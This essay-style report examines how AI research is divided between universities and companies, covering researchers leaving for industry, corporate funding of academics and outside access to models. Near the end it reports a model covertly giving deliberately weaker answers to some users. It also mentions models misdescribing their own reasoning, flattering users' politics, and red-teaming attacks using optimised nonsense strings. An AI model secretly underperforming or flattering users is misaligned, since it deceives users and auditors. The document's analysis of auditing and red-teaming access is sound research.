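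Published papers are the main reward in universities, and they also help companies decide whom to hire. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compares researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. Those with accepted papers were 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to move to a top technology firm over the next one to three years. If the two groups really were similar, acceptance caused the difference. Sanders and Schneier cite a larger difference, that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move than ten-year veterans with average citations. Those groups differ in both career stage and citations, so the comparison overstates the effect of either.

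According to Lee's account of the Census study, researchers who left for industry permanently wrote 65% fewer papers a year than similar academics and filed 530% more patents. Miserocchi and colleagues put the total loss at about 1,000 AI papers a year and 2,000 in the rest of computer science. Compared with Maganur and Kejriwal's count of AI preprints for 2021, that is a loss of around 8%, if the two counts are comparable. The lost papers would also have come from people the richest companies had wanted to hire.

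### Professors who leave

Departments lose few professors to companies in a normal year. Of the 267 professors who left in 2025, according to CRA's survey, 105 retired, 101 moved to other universities and 20 took jobs outside academia. Those 20 were well under 1% of the faculty in the survey. A *Journal of Finance* study, cited in the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*, found that 211 AI professors left North American universities between 2004 and 2018 to take jobs in industry (149) or found start-ups (62), about 14 a year.

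Departures seem to have sped up in 2026, after CRA collected its data. *The Atlantic* counted more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026). They include physicists, philosophers and economists as well as computer scientists, and joined over many years, so the count doesn't show how quickly professors are leaving. Zhang's (2026) Chinese summary of a report by The Information quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Joey Gonzalez describing a sharp rise in departures that year. Gonzalez still works at Berkeley and has to deal with the vacancies, so he is well informed but not neutral.

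Many of the people who leave universities train other researchers. Before the Stanford professor Sanmi Koyejo joined Meta in July 2026, one of his doctoral students developed Marin 32B, an open model. TuttoTech also reports that universities cancelled courses because nobody was left to teach them. Replacing people is hard. The most common reason departments failed to fill a post in 2025 was that candidates turned them down (45 of 98 cases), though some of those candidates may have preferred another university.

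Joint appointments used to reduce the loss of professors to companies. Hinton kept his post at Toronto when he joined Google in 2013, and in 2014 three Oxford professors worked for both the university and DeepMind. These professors could teach their students about company methods. Professors disagree about whether joint appointments have become rarer, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). One at New York University said they had, because of competition for talent.

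Others take leave and may not come back. Gonzalez expects most colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay there, because it would be hard to give up the labs' equipment and return to graduate students who have very little. The Census data partly support this. ifanr reports that about 70% of movers were still at companies five years later, so up to 30% had left industry. Some academics have refused to go. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

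The shortage of engineers in universities is hard to measure, because CRA's survey has no category for them. It found only 195 staff researchers in 28 departments, about 3.5% of the academic staff it counted. A department can hire an engineer with grant money, but the job ends with the grant. Students and professors then maintain the software themselves, for little credit. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites studies from several fields in which most of the code academics shared was poorly maintained and often didn't run.

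### What companies allow researchers to publish

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). A six-month embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. One told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that deciding early saved people wasted effort, according to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*.

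Both accounts can be true, because a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the ten that competitors most want. Six months isn't long by academic standards, but in a field that moves this fast, a result may lose most of its commercial value in that time.

Companies also review papers for their effect on the company's reputation. In 2020 Dave and Dastin of Reuters reported that Google had added a check on papers about "sensitive topics" to its usual search for trade secrets. A senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a study on recommendation systems. This kind of editing can change what readers think a study found, whereas an embargo only delays the finding.

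Budget cuts threatened open research at Meta. In October 2025, Stanford HAI's directors described the company's newly announced cuts to its research laboratory, FAIR, as drastic. FAIR had been one of the main sources of open research and software from industry.

Much of what companies still publish concerns safety, according to TuttoTech. Google DeepMind's list from the winter of 2024–25 fits this pattern, with a paper on stopping models from gaming their rewards, another on the limits of making models forget things, and some pure theory. Safety papers help the public and do the company little harm, and their convenience is not a reason to dismiss them. But an outsider who reads only published work will learn more about a company's safety methods than about how it trains its best models.

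### Whether the two kinds of research differ

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compares AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 whose authors worked at universities, at companies or at both. It also examines 173 well-known language and vision models.

Papers that company teams published in 2015 were 74% more likely than university papers to be among the most-cited 10% after five years. They also scored 42% higher on a measure of disruption, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing the older work it built on. In 2022, company teams produced 25 of the leading models in the sample, while academic teams produced 2.

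University teams scored higher on novelty, measured by how unusual the combinations of works in a paper's reference list were. By 2020 the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median company paper. Teams with both university and company members were the most likely to write a highly cited paper, but this advantage disappeared after controlling for team size and field. Their papers were less novel than those of purely academic teams.

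Liang and colleagues call the two contributions "nearly irreplaceable", which is stronger than their evidence, because an unusual reference list isn't the same as a new idea. A company paper that introduced a new kind of network but cited only standard work would count as conventional, and an academic paper would count as novel even if it joined two distant subjects to no purpose. The result still suggests that academics draw on a wider range of sources, which is useful if the next important idea comes from outside the mainstream.

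The range of AI research may be narrowing. Houssard cites Klinger and colleagues, who found that research was concentrating on a few tasks and methods, especially where companies were involved. He also compared the papers and software of university, company and mixed teams, starting from about 9,250 papers in four areas of AI on Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their code. Purely academic papers were still the majority and differed clearly from company ones. Mixed teams chose questions and working practices closer to industry's, and did better with both their papers and their code.

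If company partners caused this, the effect would be widespread, since joint papers make up about a quarter of AI preprints. But academics who already share a company's interests are the most likely to work with it, and a comparison of finished papers can't distinguish between the two explanations. His sample also leaves out projects that released no code, including most of the work companies keep secret.

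### What universities get wrong

The most familiar failing of universities is the pressure to publish. Munger, who writes mainly about social science, reports that many academics privately admit to reading hardly anything because reading doesn't count towards promotion. AI researchers have the same incentives, and their conferences already accept far more papers than they did a few years ago. Munger argues that if every professor uses AI to write faster, they will produce more papers that nobody reads.

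Benchmarks make the problem worse. A researcher can change one part of a method, gain a percentage point on a standard test and publish a paper with a clear numerical result. The gain may come from extra tuning or luck, and it often explains nothing. Companies also chase benchmarks, but they have more reason to, because a record score helps sell a model. Academic groups that chase them compete where they are weakest, as the 25 to 2 count shows.

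Peer review is slow. Researchers submit papers to NeurIPS in May and present them in December, and a rejected paper has to wait for another conference, so it can be more than a year old when it appears. Preprints avoid the delay but skip the checking that is supposed to distinguish academic work. The delay does the most harm to tests of commercial models, which companies may have replaced by the time a test is published.

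Academics also keep studying old models. Papers about Google's BERT were still multiplying in 2021, although OpenAI had described GPT-3, a far larger model with 175 billion weights, in 2020. BERT was the right choice for some of these papers, because its weights were public, unlike GPT-3's, and a finding about how networks store grammar may carry over to larger ones. But a student who had worked on BERT for two years also had a strong reason to write a third paper about it, whether or not that paper would be useful.

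Sanders and Schneier propose that tenure committees give credit for maintaining public software, advising governments and explaining research to the public. Committees could do this without new money, but these contributions are harder to count than citations, and a university that changes its rules alone may produce graduates whom other universities won't hire.

### The dispute in mathematics

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, including Terence Tao. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They argued that solving a problem had only ever been a proxy for the real aim of understanding the mathematics.

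People who use mathematics may not share this aim. An engineer only needs a theorem to be true, and a computer can now check that. Mathematicians have also long given their best jobs and prizes to people who solved famous problems, so the companies were copying academia's measure of success. The signatories argue that this measure worked because a person who found a hard proof almost always learned something and could teach it to others, whereas AI can now find a proof without anyone learning from it.

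The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, raised the same concern in their rules for 2027, explaining that AI had made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Authors may still use AI, but nobody may submit more than five papers, submissions are public, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. The video is a weak test of understanding because an author can rehearse it, but it is better than a text that AI could have written. Even with these rules, the public list had 1,665 submissions by November, about twice as many as either of the two previous conferences received.

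Not all leading mathematicians think universities are the only place to defend understanding. In July, minutes after receiving a Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*).

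## Company money inside universities

Many professors who stay in universities still depend partly on company money. It pays for students, computers and sometimes part of a professor's salary. It may affect which questions professors ask and what they report, which matters if university researchers are supposed to be the ones without a commercial stake.

### How the money arrives

The table describes typical arrangements. Contracts vary, and some give the company more control than this.

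| Channel | What the company can control | What it can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | The topic, the renewal and, under some contracts, a period to review papers before publication | The results |
| Unrestricted gift | Who receives it and whether there is another | How the professor spends it |
| Student fellowship | Which students and topics win | The thesis, which academics examine |
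| Cloud or model credits | Which machines or models, for how long and on what terms | The question, within those terms |
| Donated computers | The make of chip, and so much of the software | What the university runs on them |
| Joint post | Work done for the company, including whether to publish it | Tenure, teaching and university research |
| Consulting | The task and what stays confidential | The professor's other papers |
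| Shares in a start-up | Nothing directly, though the professor gains if the firm does well | The professor's research |
| Named centre | The founding theme and sometimes a seat on a board | Academic appointments, in most universities |

In most of these arrangements, the company's main power is that it can stop paying. Hardware is an exception, since the university keeps it. In July 2026 Nvidia gave one of its newest AI supercomputers to the US Navy's graduate school (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia donates a DGX GB300 to the US military’s top science school*). Nvidia can't take the machine back, but people who write programs for it will find it easier to buy Nvidia's chips next time.

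Company money also does some good. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby in which academics with industry funding published more and could work on more novel topics. However, companies may fund people who were already productive. The firms in Ahmed and Wahed's data also collaborated mainly with elite universities.

### The Grey Hoodie study

The best-known attempt to measure these ties is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), by the brothers Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto and Moustafa Abdalla of Harvard Medical School. They read the web pages and CVs of all 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, looking for money from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, at any point in a career. The percentages below leave out professors who had published too little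 information to classify.

| Professors | Direct research funding or awards | Any tie, including doctoral funding and past jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Published on the ethics of AI | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The true share with direct funding could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the 118 unclassified professors had it, to 73%, if all of them did. The 88% is even less reliable, because the figures for the four universities behind it add up to 61 professors, not 75. "Any tie" is also a broad category that includes a summer internship fifteen years ago.

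Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have direct funding than other AI professors. The study therefore found no evidence that companies singled out their most likely critics for funding, though 33 people are too few to rule it out.

The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit friendly scientists. In 1954, after research had linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies placed a full-page advertisement in over 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with health researchers. They set up a council to fund independent scientists, which by 1986 claimed to have spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. The people who chose the projects, often lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive and paid for work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. In a 1990 lawsuit,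 jurors saw a list of the universities that the council had supported.

Much of the research that tobacco companies funded was good. The tobacco case shows that honest scientists can serve a sponsor's purpose without distorting a result, because the sponsor has already chosen the questions. Abdalla and Abdalla write that they cannot prove technology companies have the same intent, since the tobacco companies' motives became clear only when lawsuits exposed their files. They also concede that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that harm from an algorithm is much harder to trace than a death from lung cancer.

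The Abdalla brothers chose the tobacco comparison partly to provoke a gut reaction, because academics who read early drafts insisted that peer review was protection enough. The comparison was effective, but disgust at cigarette companies isn't evidence about Google. The response was split, and Williams (2021) titled an interview *The paper has been very divisive*. Mohamed Abdalla, a former Google intern, told the New Statesman that he didn't think the company had a malicious plan but worried that later leaders could misuse its processes. Google itself used the brothers' main argument in 2017, when it questioned a critical report on its academic funding because Oracle, a rival, had funded the group that wrote it.

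### What drug trials show

Medicine has much better evidence that a sponsor affects results, because different people test the same product. Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, reviewed 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* and found that company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The sponsored studies' methods looked no worse on the standard checks, so a reviewer who checked only the methods would have missed the problem.

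Company-funded trials might also report better results because companies sponsor trials of drugs that really are better. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this by comparing trials that tested the same combinations of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three with other funding. Across all the drugs, a medicine appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

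The bias can enter at three stages.

- **The question.** Oostrom found that companies tended to test their drugs against weaker competitors. Such a trial can be perfectly sound and still tell a doctor little about which drug to prescribe.
- **The design.** Researchers choose the dose, the patients, the length of the trial and the statistical test. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors gained from the choices that she could observe, though she couldn't observe all of them.
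- **Publication.** Suppose two drugs are equally good and a company runs 20 fair trials, winning 10 and losing 10. If it publishes all the wins and four of the losses, readers see it win 10 times out of 14. Most of the difference that Oostrom measured came from this kind of selection.

Researchers may not admit to reporting results selectively, or even notice that they do it. The James Lind Library, which covers the history of fair tests in medicine, describes a Danish study that compared 274 trial plans with the published reports. Investigators denied having suppressed any data even where the comparison clearly showed they had.

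All three mechanisms could operate in AI. A group with free credits for one company's model will probably study that model. It chooses the benchmark and which rival models to compare, and it can drop an experiment that embarrasses its sponsor. But the effect should be weaker in AI research than in drug testing. Researchers studying why neural networks train well have no product to favour, and an academic who finds a serious flaw in a famous model gains more attention than one who finds nothing wrong. Sponsorship is most likely to matter in comparisons of commercial models and in research on what AI does to its users, to jobs or to the climate.

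### Evidence from AI and social media

Researchers have started to study whether company funding affects the findings of technology research, but no study has isolated a causal effect in AI research. The existing studies measure who funds research, who discloses that funding and who gets cited.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10% acknowledged company funding and 51% acknowledged public or nonprofit funding. Among the company-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company money may have increased citations by paying for better equipment, or companies may have chosen better researchers to fund. The 10% is a share of papers and is compatible with the Abdallas' 52%, a share of professors, because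 a professor who once won a company award has usually written many papers without it.

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked the employers listed on 58,687 papers about language processing. More than a third of the 2024 papers had an author with a company affiliation. Bosten and Kleinberg defined every such affiliation as a conflict of interest and did not test whether it changed any result.

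The most thorough study of disclosure covers social media research, which involves several of the same companies. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) searched public records for researchers' ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X across 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals. They counted funding, employment and joint papers within the three to five years for which the journals require disclosure. They found ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% disclosed any. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one. Most authors had no ties, and a tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support.

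Papers with company ties were more often about people sharing false headlines and less often about how the platforms work. This is what one would expect if companies preferred to fund research that blames users. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether companies changed what researchers studied or supported people who already studied subjects that suited the companies.

An AI version of Oostrom's study would be feasible. Hundreds of groups have compared the same commercial models on the same benchmarks, so a researcher could check whether a model scores higher when its maker gave the group money or credits. But researchers rarely disclose credits in their papers, which would make this check difficult.

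### Stanford's AI Index

Much of the evidence that companies dominate AI comes from Stanford's AI Index, including the count of 87 notable models from companies and one from universities. Google and OpenAI are among the Index's supporters, and people who work at AI companies wrote parts of it, according to Quartz.

The figures are fairly safe from this influence. Epoch AI, which supplies the model counts, publishes its database, so anyone can check them. The 2026 edition also includes findings that its supporters probably didn't welcome. It estimates that running OpenAI's GPT-4o could use more water in a year than 12 million people need to drink, and it cites an estimate that AI has added only 0.01 percentage points to a broad measure of American productivity growth.

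The choice of what to measure is harder to check. Governments and journalists rely on the Index to understand the field, and a focus on model releases, benchmark scores and investment makes companies look central. Like Epoch AI's count of models, this focus gives universities little credit for explaining failures or correcting benchmarks. Stanford may have left this work out only because it is hard to count, in which case it would have done the same without sponsors.

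### Gifts from technology founders

Observer lists nine large gifts for AI at universities and research institutes since early 2025, totalling about $1.4 billion. That is more than twice the $655 million that the National Science Foundation requested for AI in a single year. Over half of the total is a $750 million commitment by Michael and Susan Dell to the University of Texas at Austin, mainly for a medical centre designed around AI. Mark Stevens, an Nvidia board member, and his wife Mary gave $200 million to the University of Southern California to spread AI research across its subjects.

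Smaller gifts come closer to funding the study of AI itself. A group that includes Andy Konwinski, who proposed the research commons, gave $100 million for a new computing college at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which plans 50 faculty posts. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, gave Bowdoin College $50 million for work on AI and humanity, including ten posts in subjects such as philosophy and neuroscience. Private money is safest when it funds a permanent post, because the donor can't easily withdraw it from a professor who turns out to be a critic.

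The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori buys computing time from CoreWeave, a cloud company, and donates it to universities and nonprofit institutes. It had donated $108.3 million worth by May 2026, according to CNA's *Nvidia CEO's foundation buys $108 million of AI computing from CoreWeave*. The commitment has since reached $350 million, according to CFi.CN's *黄仁勋基金会3.5亿算力订单曝光 CoreWeave反弹潜力获关注* (2026). If an hour on a modern GPU costs $2.50, the first $108.3 million buys about 43 million GPU-hours, nearly as much as Britain's Isambard-AI could supply in a year. Nvidia also plans to lend engineers, whom universities badly lack, to some recipients.

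Nvidia gains from the arrangement too. It sells chips to CoreWeave, invested $2 billion in the company in January, and has promised to buy any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, under a $6.3 billion deal. Nvidia might otherwise have had to pay for the computing time that the foundation buys. The foundation's assets are mostly Nvidia shares, and the rules for American charities require it to give away more as the shares rise. It had to give away at least $120 million in 2024, according to Fortune (2024), but the rules didn't require it to spend the money at CoreWeave.

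None of this should worry a biologist who uses the computing time to model proteins, but it could matter to someone who wants to study whether AI can work with far fewer chips, or whether a competitor's chips are as good.

### Remedies and their limits

Medicine relies heavily on disclosure. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting drug and other trials, asks authors to declare grants, shares and consulting fees, and any steps they took to limit the influence of that money. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the leading conferences on language processing, does not require a declaration, and they suggest adding a box to the submission form. Some AI papers already go further. The checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) covers free compute, model access, past jobs, shares and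 relatives who work for AI companies. The paper reports that a Swiss public grant paid the bill of about $70 for model access.

Disclosure works only if people do it, and the social media study suggests that many don't. Journals could check declarations against public records, but those records are incomplete. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared them with journal editors' own CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Even an honest declaration doesn't remove the influence of the money. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore want people who study the effects of technology on society to take no money from technology companies, though they would accept company funding for many technical problems. That line is hard to draw in AI, where the person best able to test a model for bias may be an engineer with a company grant.

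Companies can pay into a pooled fund, or give to a national agency or a whole department, and let others choose the projects. The tobacco industry's research council was a pooled fund with distinguished scientists among its advisers, so pooling does little to protect independence unless sponsors have no say in which projects are funded. Companies can also leave a voluntary fund when they dislike its work. A compulsory levy would prevent that, but would need a law.

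Universities can refuse contracts that let a sponsor block or rewrite a paper. Contracts that restrict academic authors are common in sponsored drug trials, according to Devji and Busse (2017) in *Cochrane in CORR*. A company that can't block or rewrite a paper can still control the data. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg promised the US Senate that independent academics would study Facebook's effect on elections and that the company would have no prior control over what they published. The researchers then waited almost two years for the data, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025). After several papers had come out, they learned that a large share of users was missing from the data. There is no indication that Facebook did this on purpose.

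Since 2005, medical journals have also required researchers to register a trial before it starts, which makes it harder to hide one that fails. Oostrom found that the effect of sponsorship was smaller afterwards, though attitudes to openness were changing at the same time. Registration would be easier to evade in AI than in medicine, where a drug company can't secretly run a trial on hundreds of patients before registering it. An AI researcher can test a model overnight, look at the score and register the experiment the next morning.

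## What outside researchers are allowed to examine

Even a researcher with tenure, a public grant and no company money needs a model to study. Developers decide how much of each model outsiders can see, which limits the claims outsiders can check.

### Five levels of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) borrowed terms from software testing to describe access to a model. A researcher with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs. A researcher with white-box access has the weights and can do anything with them. Grey-box access lies between the two. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the developer built the model, such as its training data and code. The table divides this range into five levels.

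| Access | What a researcher can do | What a researcher can establish | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat or API | Send inputs and read outputs | That a model fails, and how often on a given set of inputs | Why it fails, and whether it fails on untested inputs |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Train a copy on chosen examples, on the developer's machines | Whether the model has abilities that its safety training hides | What changed inside the copy |
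| Internal activations | Record and change the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer | Which internal steps cause a particular answer | How training produced those steps |
| Weights | All of the above, on a copy that never changes | Results that other groups can repeat years later | What the model learned from |
| Training data, code and intermediate versions | Search the data, follow the model through training, and retrain it with changes | Which data or training choices caused a behaviour | Whether a much larger model would behave the same way |

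Companies don't always grant access in this order. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5, for example, without showing them its activations.

### Did the model memorise the test?

A developer might present a model's 90% score on a 500-question mathematics test as evidence of mathematical skill. But if the test has been online for years, the model may have learned the answers during pretraining.

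With API access, a researcher can write 500 new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. Call the share of questions the model can really solve *s*, and the share of the remaining questions whose answers it has memorised *m*. Its score on the old test is then

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*.

If the model gets 60% of the new questions right, *s* is 0.6. For the old score to be 0.9, *m* must be 0.75, so the model had memorised three-quarters of the old questions it couldn't otherwise solve. This calculation assumes the new questions are exactly as hard as the old ones. If they are slightly harder, that explains part of the gap. The researcher can also type the first half of an old question and ask the model for the rest. If the model reproduces unusual wording exactly, it has almost certainly seen the text, but a model that fails to do so may still have seen it, because developers train models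 not to recite.

To get a comparison for this result, the researcher can fine-tune a copy of the model on new questions until it has memorised the answers, then reword the questions and see how far its score falls. If the fall is similar on the old test, memorisation becomes a more likely explanation. However, a model may store what it learns in fine-tuning differently from what it learns in pretraining.

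With access to a model's activations, a researcher can test how it reaches an answer. For example, a model that solves (17 + 25) × 3 step by step should represent 42 somewhere before it produces 126. The researcher can find that representation, overwrite it with the one for 40, and see whether the answer becomes 120. If it does, the model was using the sum. If the model still answers 126, it may be recalling the answer or calculating it by a route the researcher hasn't found.

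Someone with the weights can run this experiment on every question and then give the same model to a group that doubts the result. But the weights don't include a list of the data the model was trained on.

A researcher who has the training data can search it for the questions, including translated and reworded versions. Finding them shows only that the model could have memorised the answers. Versions of the model saved during training show whether it began to answer a question correctly just after the question appeared in the training data. The most convincing experiment also requires the training code. The researcher adds a random 250 of the 500 questions to the training data, leaves out the rest, and trains a new model from scratch. Because the split was random, the difference between the model's scores on the two halves measures the effect of having seen the questions. No university could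 afford to do this with a model the size of Grok 4.

### How far testing from the outside can go

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with black-box access can prove that a model has a fault but not that it has none, because there are too many possible inputs to try. These auditors also can't tell whether the model itself refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve these problems, because language models often describe their own reasoning inaccurately.

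White-box access makes the search for faults more efficient. Someone with the weights can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the chance of a harmful answer, and use those calculations to find inputs that produce one. Some of the strongest attacks on language models are strings of apparent nonsense that no human tester would think of typing.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for signs of flattery. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simple program to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the program fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. That failure is stronger evidence than a set of conversations, but a better program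 might still succeed.

Several of the paper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests companies' models and would benefit from deeper access, but their argument is still sound for the faults that companies most need to rule out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the opposing case that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit and has advantages of its own. It shows how the system behaves in practice, and the same test works on models with completely different designs. Black-box access is enough to find out whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Swahili than in English.

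### What developers disclose

According to Stanford HAI, 45 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 were available only through an API, the most common type of release. Unrestricted open weights came second. Developers withheld the training code for 80 models and released it as open source for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the parameter count, amount of training data and training time for several of their most expensive models.

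The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover what went into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself (its abilities, risks and tests) and what happens after release (such as usage and economic effects). A company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information, whether or not the information is flattering, so the index measures openness about a model rather than its safety.

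*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest so far, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

The fall from 58 to 40 partly reflects changes in the method. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 every company had to submit a report, which led many to reveal things they had never published. In 2025 six companies submitted none, so the researchers had to look for the information themselves. But the newcomers don't explain the whole decline, because the scores of companies in both editions also fell. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The clearest case is AI21 Labs, which in 2024 disclosed the compute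 and energy it used for training but in 2025 did not, although it was still one of the three most transparent companies.

Companies that publish their models' weights don't necessarily disclose much else. IBM and AI21 Labs, which release open-weight models, averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more widely used, averaged 30. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders can't check from published information whether any of these models had memorised a test.

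### Bans, silent changes and withdrawals

Researchers must accept a company's terms of service to use its API. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited outsiders from looking for most of the sensitive flaws in their models. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, so a researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon has to ask it for that help. The company's software can't distinguish that request from a real attempt.

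Companies can close a researcher's account or sue. Reid Southen, a film artist who co-wrote a paper with Longpre and colleagues, lost accounts at Midjourney after showing that its image generator could reproduce frames from films. The paper reports that some researchers avoid the most dangerous subjects as a result, or share their findings only with friends. It also describes a strong impression that applicants to OpenAI's access programme are helped by knowing someone at the company. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the co-authors and their colleagues, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

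Companies also change and retire models, which prevents other researchers from repeating experiments. If a model solves 62 of 100 problems in one group's test in March and 48 in another's in September, the first group may have made a mistake, or the company may have updated the model, added a filter or changed the hidden instructions that precede each conversation. Outsiders usually can't tell which, and they have no way to find out if the company has withdrawn the March version.

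Anthropic briefly went further in June 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Claude would give deliberately weaker answers to requests for help building leading AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of the new model's 319-page system card, its account of the model's tests and safeguards. It expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activations, according to the passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic said that it didn't want to speed up developers who might lack its safeguards, and that its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models.

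Nathan Lambert, who writes that newsletter, had recently led work on open models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). He said he could no longer trust the best model in the world to help with his work. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that critics also worried academics wouldn't be able to benchmark the model. A group testing how well Claude could train neural networks wouldn't have known whether it was measuring Claude's ability or Anthropic's interference.

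Anthropic apologised the next day and made the restriction visible. Users who ask for such help now get an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice, so researchers can at least count those answers and exclude them. But the same system covers biology and cybersecurity, and at first it switched models even for the question "What is protein?", according to the Understanding AI article. Biology benchmark results for Fable 5 from that week would therefore include some answers from Opus 4.8 unless the researcher checked the notices and excluded them.

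Two days later, the US government's ban on foreign users forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 offline for everyone, according to the Associated Press article *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Fable 5 returned to general use about two and a half weeks later, while Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations the government had approved.

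### Safe harbours and the European code

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to people who test released models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, they would promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Companies will object that anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers in advance, or giving people a proper appeal after a suspension. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

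Computer security provides a precedent. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking. But companies can still close researchers' accounts or take legal action against them, and testing a chatbot for racial bias may not count as security research.

Companies can promise to protect outside researchers without waiting for a law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes measures including published permission to test, a place to report many kinds of harm, and a commitment not to retaliate. Researchers would lose the protection if they misused sensitive information or broke other laws. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. It protects researchers only from organisations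 that adopt it.

AI companies have mostly offered researchers free credits, which let them use the API more but don't give them deeper access to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further with a few specialist evaluators, whose staff now work inside the companies.

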